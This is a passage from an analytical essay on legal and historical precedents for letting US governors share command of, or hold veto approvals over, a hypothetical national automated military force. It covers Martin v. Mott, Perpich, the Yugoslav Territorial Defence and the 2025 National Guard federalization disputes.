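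The Supreme Court settled the legal dispute in the president's favour in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), though no governor was a party. Jacob Mott was a private in the New York militia, and his governor had obeyed the president's call. Mott failed to report for duty in 1814, and a court martial fined him $96. When a deputy marshal named Martin took his goods to collect the fine, Mott sued. He argued, among other things, that nobody had shown there was an invasion or a danger of one. New York's courts sided with him, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed their decision.

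Justice Joseph Story's opinion, which Justia reproduces, says that the power to decide whether an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that everyone else must accept his decision. Story gave several reasons:

- The president uses this power in sudden emergencies, and while soldiers stop to weigh the evidence, the enemy may succeed.
- If a senior officer could contest the president's judgment, every junior officer and soldier could too.
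- The president may rely on evidence that would not count as proof in court, or that he has to keep secret.
- When a statute lets someone act on his own opinion of certain facts, he is the only judge of those facts.

Story accepted that a president could abuse the power, but thought that frequent elections and a watchful Congress would be enough to prevent it.

A command share avoids the problem with junior officers, because only the named holders can refuse. The other reasons are harder to answer. Having to share evidence with 26 governors would make a plot hard to hide from the public, but it would also make a real military operation hard to hide from an enemy. Story's answer on abuse is weaker, because elections can't protect against a president who uses automated forces to stop them.

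Congress could still give governors a say, as Judge Tung accepts, because *Martin v. Mott* only interpreted an act Congress passed in 1795. *Martin v. Mott and the Establishment of Executive Emergency Authority* (Berns-Zieve, 2016) traces the modern approach to presidential emergency powers back to the ruling. In June 2025, however, a federal judge in California declined to extend it in a dispute over President Trump's use of the Guard.

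A rule that gave governors a share of command only over domestic operations would revive the 1812 dispute over who decides whether there is an invasion. The rule would need an exception for invasions, so that the machines would not have to wait for permission while a foreign army landed. If the president decided when the exception applied, he could declare an invasion to free himself of the governors. If each governor decided for her own state, a governor could keep the machines out of a real war, as Caleb Strong of Massachusetts withheld his state's militia in 1812.

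A designer could let the president act at once against an invasion but require a threshold of governors to approve within, say, two days for the operation to continue. That would prevent most of the dangerous delay. It would also give a president who lied about an invasion two days of control over the machines, which might be enough for a coup.

### Yugoslavia's two kinds of shared command

After Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia's leaders feared that their country might be next, and they created Territorial Defence forces alongside the federal army. Each of the six republics organised and paid for its own. The leaders wanted any invader who defeated the federal army to still meet armed resistance across the country. They expected separate forces to strengthen the country's defence, contrary to Hamilton's view that such forces would weaken a union.

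In May 1990, as Slovenia and Croatia were replacing their communist governments, the federal army ordered the Territorial Defence forces to move their weapons into army depots. Croatia lost nearly all of its arms. Some Slovenian districts refused, and Slovenia kept perhaps a third of its arms. It built a secret command structure around those weapons and declared independence in June 1991. When federal troops moved to take over the border posts, Slovenia's territorials and police blocked roads and surrounded barracks. Fewer than a hundred people died in ten days of fighting, and the federal army later withdrew.

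Critics of divided command can fairly say that this is what Hamilton feared. The republics' forces became a means of breaking up Yugoslavia, and in Croatia and Bosnia parts of the old Territorial Defence fought on opposite sides in wars much bloodier than Slovenia's. But many Slovenes would say that their republic defended an elected government against a federal army, much as Madison expected American states to do. Nationalism and economic crisis were already pulling the republics apart, so the forces did not cause the break-up by themselves. Slovenia also won with weapons that it physically held, whereas a governor with a command share would not hold the weapons.

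The command of Yugoslavia's federal army is a closer comparison. Its commander in chief was an eight-member presidency, with one member from each of the six republics and each of Serbia's two provinces. In March 1991 the army's leaders asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency. The proposal needed five of the eight votes, so four refusals were enough to block it, and it failed. The member for Bosnia, himself a Serb, was among those who refused. The generals did not go ahead without the vote.

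Two months later Serbia and its allies kept the Croatian member from taking his turn as chairman. The federal army therefore had no working commander in chief when Slovenia declared independence. Troops went in anyway, and civilians had little control over how the generals ran the campaign. The presidency, whose threshold rule had prevented a crackdown in March, was by June too divided to direct the army.

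With locked machines, the troops could not have moved in June without enough approvals, which would have protected Slovenia. But the machines would also have stayed locked if a foreign army had crossed the border that week, unless the rule let somebody use them against an invader.

### The stand-off at Shelby Park

Texas came close to a confrontation of this kind in January 2024. Governor Greg Abbott's National Guard troops, on state active duty, took over Shelby Park on the Rio Grande in Eagle Pass. They fenced it off and kept out the federal Border Patrol. Two days later a woman and two children drowned in the river nearby. The federal government complained that Texas had turned its agents away that night, and Texas denied that its troops had prevented a rescue.

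Later that month the Supreme Court let federal agents cut razor wire that Texas had put up along the river, but its order did not settle who controlled the park. Abbott replied that Texas was being invaded and had a right to defend itself under the constitutional exception that lets an invaded state go to war. Twenty-five other Republican governors supported him. President Biden could have tried to end the stand-off by federalizing the Texas Guard, as some Democrats urged, but he did not.

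In 1812 Governor Strong denied the president's claim that there was a danger of invasion, while in 2024 Governor Abbott claimed that there was an invasion and the president denied it. Both governors disagreed with the president's policy, and their views of the facts suited their politics. If governors were asked to judge emergencies, their judgments would often follow their politics in the same way.

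Abbott seized the park with his own troops, so he did not need a command share. But critics could fairly object that a host governor's veto would fragment border defence. If machines guarded the border, every patrol would take place inside some state, and a governor who thought the president too lenient or too harsh could refuse to let them work on her stretch. Defence would then differ between Texas and California depending on which party governed each state. Requiring a set number of governors to act together would avoid this, because no single governor could block a patrol.

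CNAS set up a similar clash a few months later. *Stress-Testing State Power* (2024) describes two exercises that CNAS ran that May, one of them on the use of the National Guard in a protest. The scenario was set in October 2024, a month before the presidential election, with a Republican governor of Texas, a Democratic president seeking re-election and foreign interference in the background. The players included former heads of federal agencies, government lawyers and senior Guard leaders. CNAS asked each of them to decide as the official they were playing would, considering the constitution, the law and the politics.

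The exercise was meant to show how officials might behave when their legal powers conflict, and CNAS concluded that such disagreements can create tensions that need new policies. The players may have been more restrained than the officials they played. CNAS notes that many had served in nonpolitical posts and that they shared a vision of how government works when it serves the public. A governor and president fighting an election might share much less. The scenario also gave both sides their current powers, so it did not test joint command.

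### One officer with two commanders

The military developed its answer to divided command through disaster relief. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, about 50,000 Guard members from across the country served under governors, while more than 20,000 regular troops served under the president. President Bush's staff proposed that one officer command both forces in Louisiana, answering to the governor for the Guard and to the president for the regular troops. Governor Kathleen Blanco refused because she wanted to keep control of her Guard, so the two forces worked under separate commanders.

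In a paper for the Air War College, Dudley cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that in disasters like this one the military had not combined help from its different parts well enough to achieve unity of command.

The remedy was the dual-status commander, an officer who commands state and federal troops at the same time. Congress opened this legal authority to commanders of Guard units in 2003, three years before the date Dudley gives, and the military used it the following year at the G8 summit in Georgia. After Katrina, the military expected to use it more often. Under a 2011 law, reproduced on GovInfo, a dual-status commander "should be the usual and customary" arrangement when regular troops and the Guard help civil authorities together. Governors helped work out the details. *Guard's role in disaster response defined more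 clearly* quotes Governor Heineman as saying that, for governors, the effort is about partnership and a clear chain of command. The military has since used dual-status commanders for Hurricane Sandy and the Covid-19 pandemic.

Section 325 of Title 32, in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), lets a Guard officer serve in both roles if the president authorizes it and the governor consents. They may do this in advance, so that they don't have to negotiate during a disaster such as a flood. The officer then receives federal orders through one chain of command and state orders through another, and passes each order only to the troops it concerns. The governor cannot direct the regular troops, and the president cannot direct Guard members who remain under the governor. Another part of the 2011 law, quoted by CounselStack, states that neither leader gives up any authority over their own forces.

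A dual-status commander gives the military unity of effort, as General Steve Nordhaus, the head of the National Guard Bureau, told a course for these commanders in 2024 (Pena, 2024, *Nordhaus Reinforces National Guard's Dual Status Commander Role*). The arrangement does not give full unity of command, because the president and the governor can still issue conflicting orders. If they do, the officer can only report the conflict and ask them to resolve it.

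Supporters of shares can draw two lessons from this. A governor's consent need not slow an emergency response if she gives it beforehand, on agreed conditions, and two governments can share authority over an operation while one officer runs it. A share rule could work similarly. Governors would help decide whether the machines may operate in a state, for what purpose and for how long, and a single commander would then direct them without asking again. The Constitution already does something like this for foreign wars, since Congress declares them and the president commands the forces.

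But a dual-status commander can be appointed only when the governor and the president both agree to it. Blanco's refusal prevented one in 2005, and a president who does not want to share control can leave the two forces separate or try to federalize the Guard. The arrangement has worked in storms and at summits, where the state and federal governments mostly wanted the same thing. At Little Rock and Shelby Park, they disagreed about whether the operation should happen at all, so no officer could have carried out both sides' orders.

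In Washington, D.C., Section 325 gives the governor's power of consent to the commanding general of the D.C. Guard, who already answers to the president. This would make coordination in the capital easy, but no independent official would have to agree to it.

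## The case that a share can be taken back: Perpich v. Department of Defense

Some sceptics doubt that governors would still hold their shares when a president wanted to misuse the force, though supporters and other critics assume they would. If Congress creates the shares by an ordinary statute, it can abolish them by another, and a president who finds them an obstacle will ask it to do so.

Governors have already lost a power like this once. A 1952 federal statute required their consent before the military could order their Guard members to certain kinds of duty. In the mid-1980s a few governors refused, and in 1986 Congress barred governors from withholding consent to overseas duty over disagreement with the mission. Four years later, in Perpich v. Department of Defense, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress could do this because the Constitution did not require the governors'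 consent.

### From state militia to federal reserve

The Constitution's Militia Clauses let Congress call out the militia for only three purposes: to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. They also let Congress organise, arm and discipline the militia, while the states appoint its officers and train it under rules set by Congress. The Army Clause lets Congress raise and support armies on the one condition that no appropriation lasts more than two years. Governors lost much of their power over the militia because Congress found ways to bring the same citizens under the Army Clause.

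In 1792 Congress ordered every able-bodied white man aged 18 to 45 to enrol in the militia and buy his own musket. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts in its Perpich opinion that Americans virtually ignored this order for more than a century. The states had undisputed control of a force that was seldom ready to fight. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt called the militia law "obsolete and worthless", and Congress repealed it.

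The Dick Act of 1903, named after Charles Dick, an Ohio congressman and Guard officer, turned the organised part of the militia into the National Guard and gave it federal money, regular army instructors and the army's structure. The president could call the Guard out for up to nine months, and Congress expected it to serve only on American soil. In 1908 Congress made the Guard available abroad. Four years later Attorney General George Wickersham advised that this was unconstitutional. He reasoned that the militia could be called out only for the three purposes in the Constitution, and that a soldier in a foreign country cannot be there to enforce American law.

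In 1912 the federal government's own lawyer upheld a constitutional limit that favored the states. Congress got around it with the National Defense Act of 1916, which let the president draft Guard members into the army. Once drafted, they were no longer in the militia, so the limits on using the militia no longer applied to them. The act also introduced federal pay for drills. Burgess, Beveridge and Hargrove (1990), in *The National Guard, The Montgomery Amendment and Its Implications*, describe how fiercely state Guard leaders fought over this pay, since a government that paid for drills would also want to check attendance.

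When the Supreme Court upheld the wartime draft in 1918, it said that the states controlled the militia only to the extent that Congress had not used its power to raise armies, and that this control could shrink or even "totally disappear". Congress relied on that ruling in 1933, when it introduced dual enlistment and based each soldier's federal membership on the Army Clause. The 1933 act did not require governors' consent to federal duty, and the congressional reports on it did not discuss requiring it, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents* in Perpich.

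### A veto that governors hardly used

The Armed Forces Reserve Act of 1952 gave governors their veto. Until then, the government could order the Guard's federal reserve to active duty only in a national emergency. For short tours and for volunteers, the act replaced that condition with a requirement for the governor's consent. These provisions are now subsections (b) and (d) of 10 U.S.C. 12301. In 1986 Congress took back much of the veto but kept the wider power over the Guard that it had gained in 1952.

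Nobody seems to have recorded why Congress included the consent rule. Burgess and his co-authors, three Guard officers writing for the Army War College, found no explanation in the Congressional Record, in the Guard's magazine or in a cursory search of the papers of its chief lobbyist. Their best evidence was a letter from the magazine's retired founding editor, recalling events from 34 years earlier. He suggested that the head of the Air Force had been trying to take operational control of the new Air National Guard and the Guard's leaders wanted to stop him. If so, the rule was meant to protect the generals who ran each state's Guard, not to give governors a say in foreign policy.

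The evidence for this is thin, but it fits how governors used the rule. They routinely consented for more than thirty years, even when Air Guard crews who had not been mobilised flew cargo to Vietnam.

In 1985 Governor George Deukmejian of California, a Republican, refused to send 450 Guard members to an exercise in Honduras. Burgess and colleagues found that his Guard's commanders feared the U.S. Army would make them leave their tanks behind for the Honduran army. His objection had little to do with President Reagan's policy there. Texas sent troops instead.

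Governor Joseph Brennan of Maine, a Democrat, objected to the policy itself. The Reagan administration was supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government from bases in Honduras, and Brennan stopped 48 of his Guard members from going to Honduras. The Supreme Court places this shortly after California's refusal, and Burgess and colleagues date it to 1986. Thirteen of the 48 belonged to a press unit, and the rest were engineers who were to help build a road. Several other Democratic governors then said they had refused or would refuse, including Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, who was preparing to run for president.

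The refusals made no military difference, but the Pentagon took them seriously. By then the Army National Guard provided 46% of the army's combat units. James Webb, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for reservists, reminded a Senate committee that the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut had withheld their militia from the War of 1812. Officers began to discuss moving units out of the Guard and into the Army Reserve or the Air Force Reserve, where governors have no say. A senior Guard officer asked how long that would take, and the answer for the Air Guard was "nearly overnight", because the federal government owned its equipment and facilities. Moving the Army Guard would have taken longer because the states owned its armouries.

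The Guard's own leaders then looked for a compromise. They did not want Congress to abolish the consent rule, because that would insult the governors and a governor might need her soldiers after a hurricane. They turned to Representative G. V. "Sonny" Montgomery of Mississippi, a retired Guard general, who proposed barring governors from refusing consent to duty abroad because of its "location, purpose, type, or schedule". The House debated the Montgomery Amendment for about half an hour on 14 August 1986 and passed it by 261 votes to 159, as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. In 1987 Senator James Exon of Nebraska tried to restore the old veto, except where the president certified that national defence required the deployment. The Senate rejected his proposal by 66 votes to 29.

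Sceptics of giving governors a share of command put most weight on the order of events. Governors kept the veto while they did not use it against a president's policy, and lost it within about two years of starting to. Guard leaders, who were best placed to defend the veto, also wanted modern equipment and important missions, and they judged these worth giving up part of it.

### How the case reached the Supreme Court

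Minnesota Guard members went on three training missions to Central America in January 1987. Governor Rudy Perpich said he would have refused consent to one of them if the Montgomery Amendment had not barred him from refusing, and he sued the Defense Department. He argued that the Constitution reserves the training of the militia to the states, so Congress could not order his Guard abroad to train without his consent.

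A federal district judge ruled against Perpich, but in December 1988 a three-judge appeals panel sided with him, two to one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rules for State Control of National Guard*, the majority held that the framers had designed the militia "to serve as a check on the potential abuse of military power". It held that Congress could override the states' authority over training only in a war or a declared emergency. This reasoning, which was the law of the case for a few weeks, is close to the argument that supporters of governors' shares take from Hamilton and Madison.

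The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. In June 1989 it decided for the government by seven votes to two, as the Los Angeles Times' *Court Says U.S. Has Final Power Over Guardsmen* reported. Judge Magill, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion in the 8th Circuit's *Rudy Perpich v. United States Dep't Of Def* (1989). He reasons that if a state claims the right to train the militia and Congress replies that it is training the army, Congress prevails, because nothing in the Militia Clauses limits its power over the army.

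Judge Heaney, who had been in the panel's majority, wrote the dissent. He accused his colleagues of writing the Militia Clause out of the Constitution "with a few strokes of the word processor". He thought the refusals had not harmed the Guard, and that the president could declare an emergency if there were real danger, as Reagan had done in connection with the bombing of Libya in 1986.

The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, filed in a parallel case that Dukakis had already lost, gives a good answer to Heaney's distinction between peacetime and emergencies. The Constitution allows the use of the militia for only three purposes, and fighting a war abroad is not one of them. If the Militia Clauses stopped Congress from training Guard members in Honduras, they must also have stopped it from sending the Guard to France in 1917. Perpich did not want to say that, but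 the text contains no exception for emergencies that would let him avoid it.

### Three hats

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the full appeals court's decision in June 1990. Justice Stevens's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Minnesota accepts that Congress may enlist every Guard member in a federal reserve as well as in the state's Guard.
2. When the army orders a member to active duty, she takes off her state militia hat and puts on her army hat. Until she returns, she does not belong to the militia.
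3. Any training she does in that time is therefore the army's training, and the states' right to train the militia does not apply to it.
4. The Militia Clauses give Congress extra powers, and do not reduce its power to raise armies.
5. Since the Constitution did not require the governors' consent in 1952, Congress could withdraw it in 1986.

Stevens added that the justices were not judging whether either decision was wise. He also thought Minnesota had lost little, because the governor himself said that at most several hundred of the state's about 13,000 Guard members would be away on federal training at any time.

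Perpich's difficulty began with dual enlistment. Challenging it might have given him a stronger constitutional argument, but it would have put at risk the federal money that came with it. The Justice Department stressed that no state has to keep a National Guard, and that each state had decided the money and training were worth the loss of control.

Attorneys general from 23 states sided with the federal government and asked the Supreme Court to uphold the Montgomery Amendment, while five supported Minnesota. Delaware was among the 23, though the Los Angeles Times reported that it had backed Minnesota in the appeals court. Attorneys general do not speak for governors, and in many states voters elect them separately. Still, if the federal government wanted to take back a share of command, some of the states that held one would probably help it.

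A supporter of shared command might say that Perpich was about foreign policy, and that a veto over the use of machines at home is a different matter. The Justice Department itself distinguished the two. It wrote that Madison had worried about a federal army oppressing a state, whereas Perpich wanted to influence what the United States did in Central America. (It also called fears of federal conquest "exaggerated", and said that nothing since had made them relevant unless one thought the Civil War was "wrongly decided".) So the justices did not have to consider how much a governor's veto might matter to people's freedom at home.

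That is a fair reading of the case, but it doesn't help much. Stevens's reasoning depends on whether the soldiers are in the army, not on where they go. A national automated force would be an easier case than the Guard because its machines would never have belonged to a state militia. The government would not need dual enlistment or a switch from state to federal status to bring them under the Army Clause. Any shares governors held in such a force would come only from Congress.

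### What governors kept

Congress could have removed the whole consent rule in 1986 and did not. Governors still have these powers over their Guards:

- A governor may refuse to release Guard members for short tours or voluntary duty abroad if she needs them for a local emergency. Both sides in Perpich agreed on this. The government also seemed to accept that she could refuse if the orders took so many people that the state could no longer train its force for local service.
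- The Montgomery Amendment covers only duty outside the United States, its territories and its possessions. For short tours and voluntary duty at home under section 12301(b) and (d), a governor may still refuse because she dislikes the mission.
- Under 32 U.S.C. 104(c), the federal government may not change the branch, organisation or allotment of a Guard unit that lies wholly within one state unless the governor approves.
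- Under 32 U.S.C. 109(c), a state may keep a defence force of its own. By 1990 at least 30 states had passed laws for one, and at least 10,000 people had joined.

Perpich thought the emergency veto was nearly worthless. To use it, a governor would have to predict an emergency and then persuade the Pentagon that she needed the few hundred people on the list when more than 12,000 others were staying at home. He was probably right about training, which involves few people at a time.

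The veto over domestic duty is the closest that current law comes to giving governors a share in domestic operations, but Congress has left it in place while making it easy to avoid. The military needs a governor's consent only if it orders duty under subsection (b) or (d). If the president declares a national emergency, he can instead use section 12302, which does not require that consent.

Every power on the list rests on a federal statute. Article I, section 10 of the Constitution bars states from keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, so a governor who lost her share could not easily build her own machines instead. The justices in Perpich cited that rule as evidence that the federal government is supreme in military affairs.

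State militias do not count as troops in this sense. But Stevens quoted an Illinois court's 1879 definition of a militia as armed citizens who train, return to their usual jobs, and do not stay on duty like a standing army. Drones kept in a hangar all year do not fit that description well. No court seems to have ruled on the point, but a governor who bought armed drones to replace the share Congress had taken away might well need its permission.

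### Money as leverage

Instead of changing the law, the federal government can sometimes get its way by threatening to withhold its funding for the Guard, which covered more than 90% of the Guard's expenses in the late 1980s.

Governor Richard Celeste of Ohio opposed sending an engineer brigade from his Guard to Honduras in 1989. The head of the National Guard Bureau, the federal office that deals with the state Guards, threatened to "withdraw the Ohio National Guard from Ohio". Burgess and colleagues report that Celeste faced a bill of $256 million a year and consented.

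Such threats can fail. In 1973 Exon, then governor of Nebraska, cancelled his infantry brigade's training trip to Colorado because fuel was short and farmers needed it to dry their corn. The Bureau's chief also suggested taking units away, but Exon put pressure on the army's civilian leadership, which told the chief to back off. The law was much the same in both cases, but in 1973 the chief's superiors were unwilling to fight the governor.

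Governors also lost work for their Guard units without any threat. When the army's regional headquarters in Texas needed a brigade to lead a road-building project in Central America, the logical choice was a Missouri Guard brigade that had done the job well before. Headquarters doubted that it could rely on the Guard while Minnesota and Massachusetts were suing, so it chose an Army Reserve brigade. Missouri's attorney general was one of the 23 who later supported the government. The planners passed over Missouri because of what other governors had done, even though the Montgomery Amendment had already removed most of the risk that governors would block deployments.

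Something similar could happen with machines. Suppose Congress paid for some drones that needed governors' approval and some that did not. Generals planning an operation would prefer the drones they could be sure of using, and they would ask for more of those the next year. After a decade, governors' shares might still be valid but cover only a small and ageing part of the force.

### Two recent tests

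The rule in 32 U.S.C. 104(c) was put to a hard test in 2024, when the Air Force wanted to move several states' Air National Guard space units into the Space Force. These units did work such as operating satellite communications and watching for missile launches. Congress had created the Space Force in 2019 as a separate service with no National Guard, so the move would permanently remove the units from their governors' command.

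The governors had a legal right to refuse the transfers, so the Air Force asked Congress to override that right. Nearly all the governors, from both parties, objected. The defence authorization act enacted that December still let the Air Force make the transfers without their consent, though individual members could choose to stay in the Guard.

The rule partly worked, because the Air Force could not take the units without asking Congress in public. A command share based on a statute would likewise protect the country from a president acting alone, but not from one whose party controlled Congress. Governors have no votes there, so they could not block a repeal even if all fifty objected. The transfer did not need a separate law because, like the Montgomery Amendment, it went into the annual defence authorization bill, which few members want to vote down. A repeal of governors' shares could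 pass the same way, deep in a long bill that also raised soldiers' pay.

The 2025 dispute did not involve Congress. In August the National Guard Bureau told every state to set up a "quick reaction force" for civil disturbances, with common timelines, training and equipment. In the commentary *Command Responsibility at Home*, Humpal (2026), an Air Force officer, argues that this may matter more than the better-known court cases about deployments. Governors still command these units and decide whether to send them out, but soldiers who spend their time practising with shields in formation will get good at that and have less time to prepare for wildfires or cyberattacks.

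Humpal accepts that the directive was legal and has advantages, since units that have trained together in the same way can respond to a riot faster. But he objects that many governors treat the Guard as an emergency service and leave Washington to decide what it prepares for. He wants governors to write their own rules on which missions come first and when soldiers may help control crowds.

The lesson for shared command is that the right to approve orders gives governors less control if someone else decides which orders need approval. A federal agency might rule that "operations" need governors' approval but "exercises" do not, and then send armed drones on an exercise over a city the week before an election. Governors would need to help write these definitions, or have a court that could enforce them.

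### Can states take the power back themselves?

Some activists want state legislatures to restore what Congress removed. Their "Defend the Guard" bills would keep a state's Guard out of combat unless Congress had declared war or specifically authorised the fighting. McKnight (2026), who chairs the group that promotes the bills, defends them to a committee of the Maryland legislature in *Constitutionality of "Defend the Guard" Legislation*. He argues that Perpich was about training and so has little bearing on combat, and that the federal government cannot force state officials to run its programmes.

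The claim about Perpich is weak. Stevens wrote that militia membership did not exempt First World War soldiers from a valid federal order, whether for combat or training. McKnight himself says that the bills would not invalidate federal activation orders and would cover only forces and resources under state control. But soldiers on their way to combat under Title 10 are no longer under state control. A state could refuse to help with the paperwork and might embarrass a president into asking Congress first, but it could not keep the soldiers at home, and it would risk the kind of threat that Ohio faced.

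### Writing the shares into the Constitution

A better reply from supporters of shares is that Congress should not be able to remove them. Judge Heaney argued in his 8th Circuit dissent that the framers wrote certain powers into the Constitution so that politicians could not remove them in the heat of the moment. The governors' consent rule had no such protection, and Congress removed most of it after half an hour of debate in the House.

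Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can ask for a convention to propose one, though no such convention has ever been held. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify the amendment. The president has no formal role. Ratification works like a 38-of-50 threshold rule, with state legislatures or conventions as the holders, so its blocking coalition is 50 − 38 + 1 = 13 states. Any 13 states could therefore keep governors' shares out of the Constitution or, once the shares were in it, prevent their repeal.

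The votes of the 1980s give a rough idea of how much difference it would have made if the consent rule had been part of the Constitution. The Montgomery Amendment got 261 of the 420 votes cast in the House, 19 short of the 280 needed for a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, the 66 votes against restoring the veto in 1987 were more than two-thirds of those cast, so senators might have agreed to a repeal. The repeal would then have needed ratification by 38 states, at a time when 23 attorneys general were on the government's side.

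Adding shares of command to the Constitution would be very hard. The most recent amendment was ratified in 1992, and Congress had proposed it in 1789. Members of the president's party would have little reason to propose limits on him, and the other party would expect to hold the presidency before long. The best time would probably be before the automated force existed, when nobody knew which president the shares would restrain, but that is also when voters would find the danger hardest to take seriously.

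The wording would matter as much as the votes. The states' right to train the militia has been in the Constitution since 1788, and Congress got round it without touching the text, by enlisting the same people in something that it did not call a militia. An amendment that gave governors shares in "the automated forces of the Army" would invite the same treatment, since Congress could give the next generation of drones to the Border Patrol. To avoid this, it would have to:

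- cover every armed machine that the federal government controls, whatever the agency and whatever the name;
- say that it limits both the power of Congress to raise armies and the president's power as commander in chief;
- define the operations that need approval, so that an agency could not relabel them as training;
- forbid the government to cut a state's money because of how its governor voted.

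Congress could still decide how many machines to buy, and a future Supreme Court would still interpret the words. Under Article V, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, even if the other 49 agree. A similar clause could protect each governor's share more strongly, but it would also make mistakes nearly impossible to correct. If the threshold proved so high that the country could not defend itself, a single state could prevent anyone from lowering it.

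As a middle course, the Constitution could say only that no president may use automated forces inside the country without the approval of a set number of governors, and leave the procedures, deadlines and details of the locks to Congress. Congress could then repair a bad design by ordinary statute but could not abolish the governors' shares. The amendment would still bind only officials who obeyed it. If a president were ready to ignore the Constitution, it would matter more whether his engineers could replace the governors' keys.

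## Whether a governor's objection stops a president: California, Oregon and Illinois, 2025–2026

Supporters of giving governors a share of command assume that governors would sometimes refuse a president. In 2025, President Trump took Guard members in California, Oregon and Illinois into federal service under 10 U.S.C. 12406 over the objections of Governors Gavin Newsom, Tina Kotek and JB Pritzker. California came first, and according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*, no president had used the statute over a governor's objection before.

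All three governors objected, but the call-ups went ahead. Soldiers stayed in Los Angeles for about six months but hardly appeared in public in Portland and Chicago. Since all three governors had objected, something else must explain the difference.

| | California | Oregon | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-up | 7 June 2025 | 28 September 2025 | 4 October 2025 |
| Guard members | 4,000 from California | 200 from Oregon, then others from California | 300 from Illinois, then others from Texas |
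| First court order against it | 12 June, suspended within hours | 4 October | 9 October |
| Time on the streets | June to December | Next to none | Next to none |
| Outcome | Newsom regained control on 31 December 2025; appeals court ruled for the state on 23 October 2026 | Judge barred the deployment for good; administration dropped its appeal | Supreme Court ruled against the president on 23 December 2025 |

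### Los Angeles, June 2025

The Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) recounts how the dispute began. On 6 June, people protesting immigration raids threw lumps of concrete at federal officers in downtown Los Angeles and battered a garage gate with large wheeled dumpsters. The city police arrived about an hour after the officers asked for help. The next day, in nearby Paramount, a confrontation lasted more than seven hours. Some protesters threw fireworks and a Molotov cocktail, and a thrown object shattered a border officer's wrist.

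That day Trump signed a memorandum calling up at least 2,000 Guard members to protect federal staff and property. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered 2,000 California Guard members into federal service for 60 days. He addressed the order to the state's adjutant general, the officer who runs its Guard. He headed it "Through: The Governor of California", but Newsom received it only when the adjutant general forwarded it. On 9 June Hegseth called up another 2,000, and California sued the same day.

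The administration also sent about 700 Marines, who belonged to the regular forces and so did not have to be taken from any governor. On 13 June, Marines guarding a federal building detained a man who had crossed their tape, and later released him. A veto over the federalization of his Guard would not have let Newsom stop the Marines, and a similar veto would not let a governor stop a national force of machines.

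Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the case on 12 June and ruled for the state that day. He found that none of the statute's conditions had been met, and that the order had not gone "through" the governor as the statute requires. He also accepted that the state would lose thousands of people who fight fires and help stop the fentanyl trade. The Ninth Circuit suspended his ruling within hours.

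On 19 June three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously extended the suspension. They rejected the administration's main argument, that no court could review the president's decision. They reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to call out the militia, so the president's authority came from a statute, and courts decide what statutes mean. But they also held, following *Martin v. Mott* and later cases, that their review had to be "highly deferential". The president's decision would stand, even if it was wrong, as long as it was "a colorable assessment of the facts and law", meaning one that an honest person could plausibly reach. The judges thought the decision probably met that test, because the violence had interfered with the enforcement of immigration law.

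The judges also gave the words "through the governors" very little force. Under California law the adjutant general can issue orders in the governor's name, so sending him the order was probably enough. Even if it was not, they thought the mistake would not justify returning control of the Guard to Newsom. *Ninth Circuit Rules for Trump on National Guard Deployment* (Turley, 2025) presents the decision as a rejection of Newsom's claim to a veto, which is a fair reading. In a brief quoted by the California Attorney General, former governors from both parties complained that federal officials had not consulted Newsom. The judges' reading gives a governor something closer to a right to be notified than a right to be consulted.

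### What the troops did

In June California conceded that Guard members could protect federal staff and property if the president had called them up lawfully, and it had no evidence yet that they were doing anything else. Evidence of other work emerged at a trial in August, and on 2 September Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. Guard members and Marines had set up traffic blockades and controlled crowds, and some had joined immigration agents on raids well away from any federal building. Breyer rejected the administration's argument that the Constitution allowed such work when it protected federal officers. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops, testified that a Border Patrol chief had questioned his loyalty when he objected to an operation in MacArthur Park.

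The Ninth Circuit suspended this ruling too, and in January 2026 it put what appears to be the appeal on hold (Ninth Circuit, 2026). Breyer's limits on the troops' work therefore never took effect.

The same thing could happen under a share rule. A governor might approve machines to guard a courthouse and find them at a roadblock a week later because someone had decided the roadblock also protected federal officers. Her approval would have to specify tasks and places that the machines could recognise, or she would be back in court over what she had agreed to.

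The deployment also continued past 60 days. In August the administration ordered the remaining troops to stay in federal service through Election Day, as the California Attorney General (2025) noted. By late October their number had fallen to several hundred, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Orders Trump to End National Guard Troop Deployment in LA* (2025). The administration later kept some troops beyond Election Day, months after the protests that had justified the call-up.

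### Portland and Chicago

On 28 September Hegseth called up 200 Oregon Guard members for Portland, where people had been protesting outside an immigration building since June. Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the call-up on 4 October. Although she applied the Ninth Circuit's deferential test, she wrote that the president's view of Portland was "untethered to the facts".

The administration then sent California Guard members already in federal service to Portland instead. In a press release, *Attorney General Bonta* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the administration of trying to get around Immergut's order. On the evening of 5 October, she barred it from deploying any state's federalized Guard members in Oregon.

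A brief filed in *Oregon v. Trump* (2026) recounts that the administration asked the appeals court for emergency relief only from the order of 4 October. When a divided Ninth Circuit panel suspended that order on 20 October, the wider order still kept the troops off the streets. Eight days later the court's active judges voted to rehear the matter, which cancelled the panel's decision. The Los Angeles Times reports that the panel had relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. The panel's decision also prompted Judge Bybee's statement on the Domestic Violence Clause.

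Immergut held a full trial at the end of October. In November she permanently barred the deployment after finding that the protests were not a rebellion and had not significantly impeded the government's work. The administration appealed, then asked in January 2026 to drop the case. Chief Judge Murguia (2026) dismissed the appeals on 17 February, and Immergut's order remains in effect, according to AlterNet's *'Facts mattered'*. A few Oregon Guard members apparently spent one night at the immigration building around the time of her first order, but none patrolled the city.

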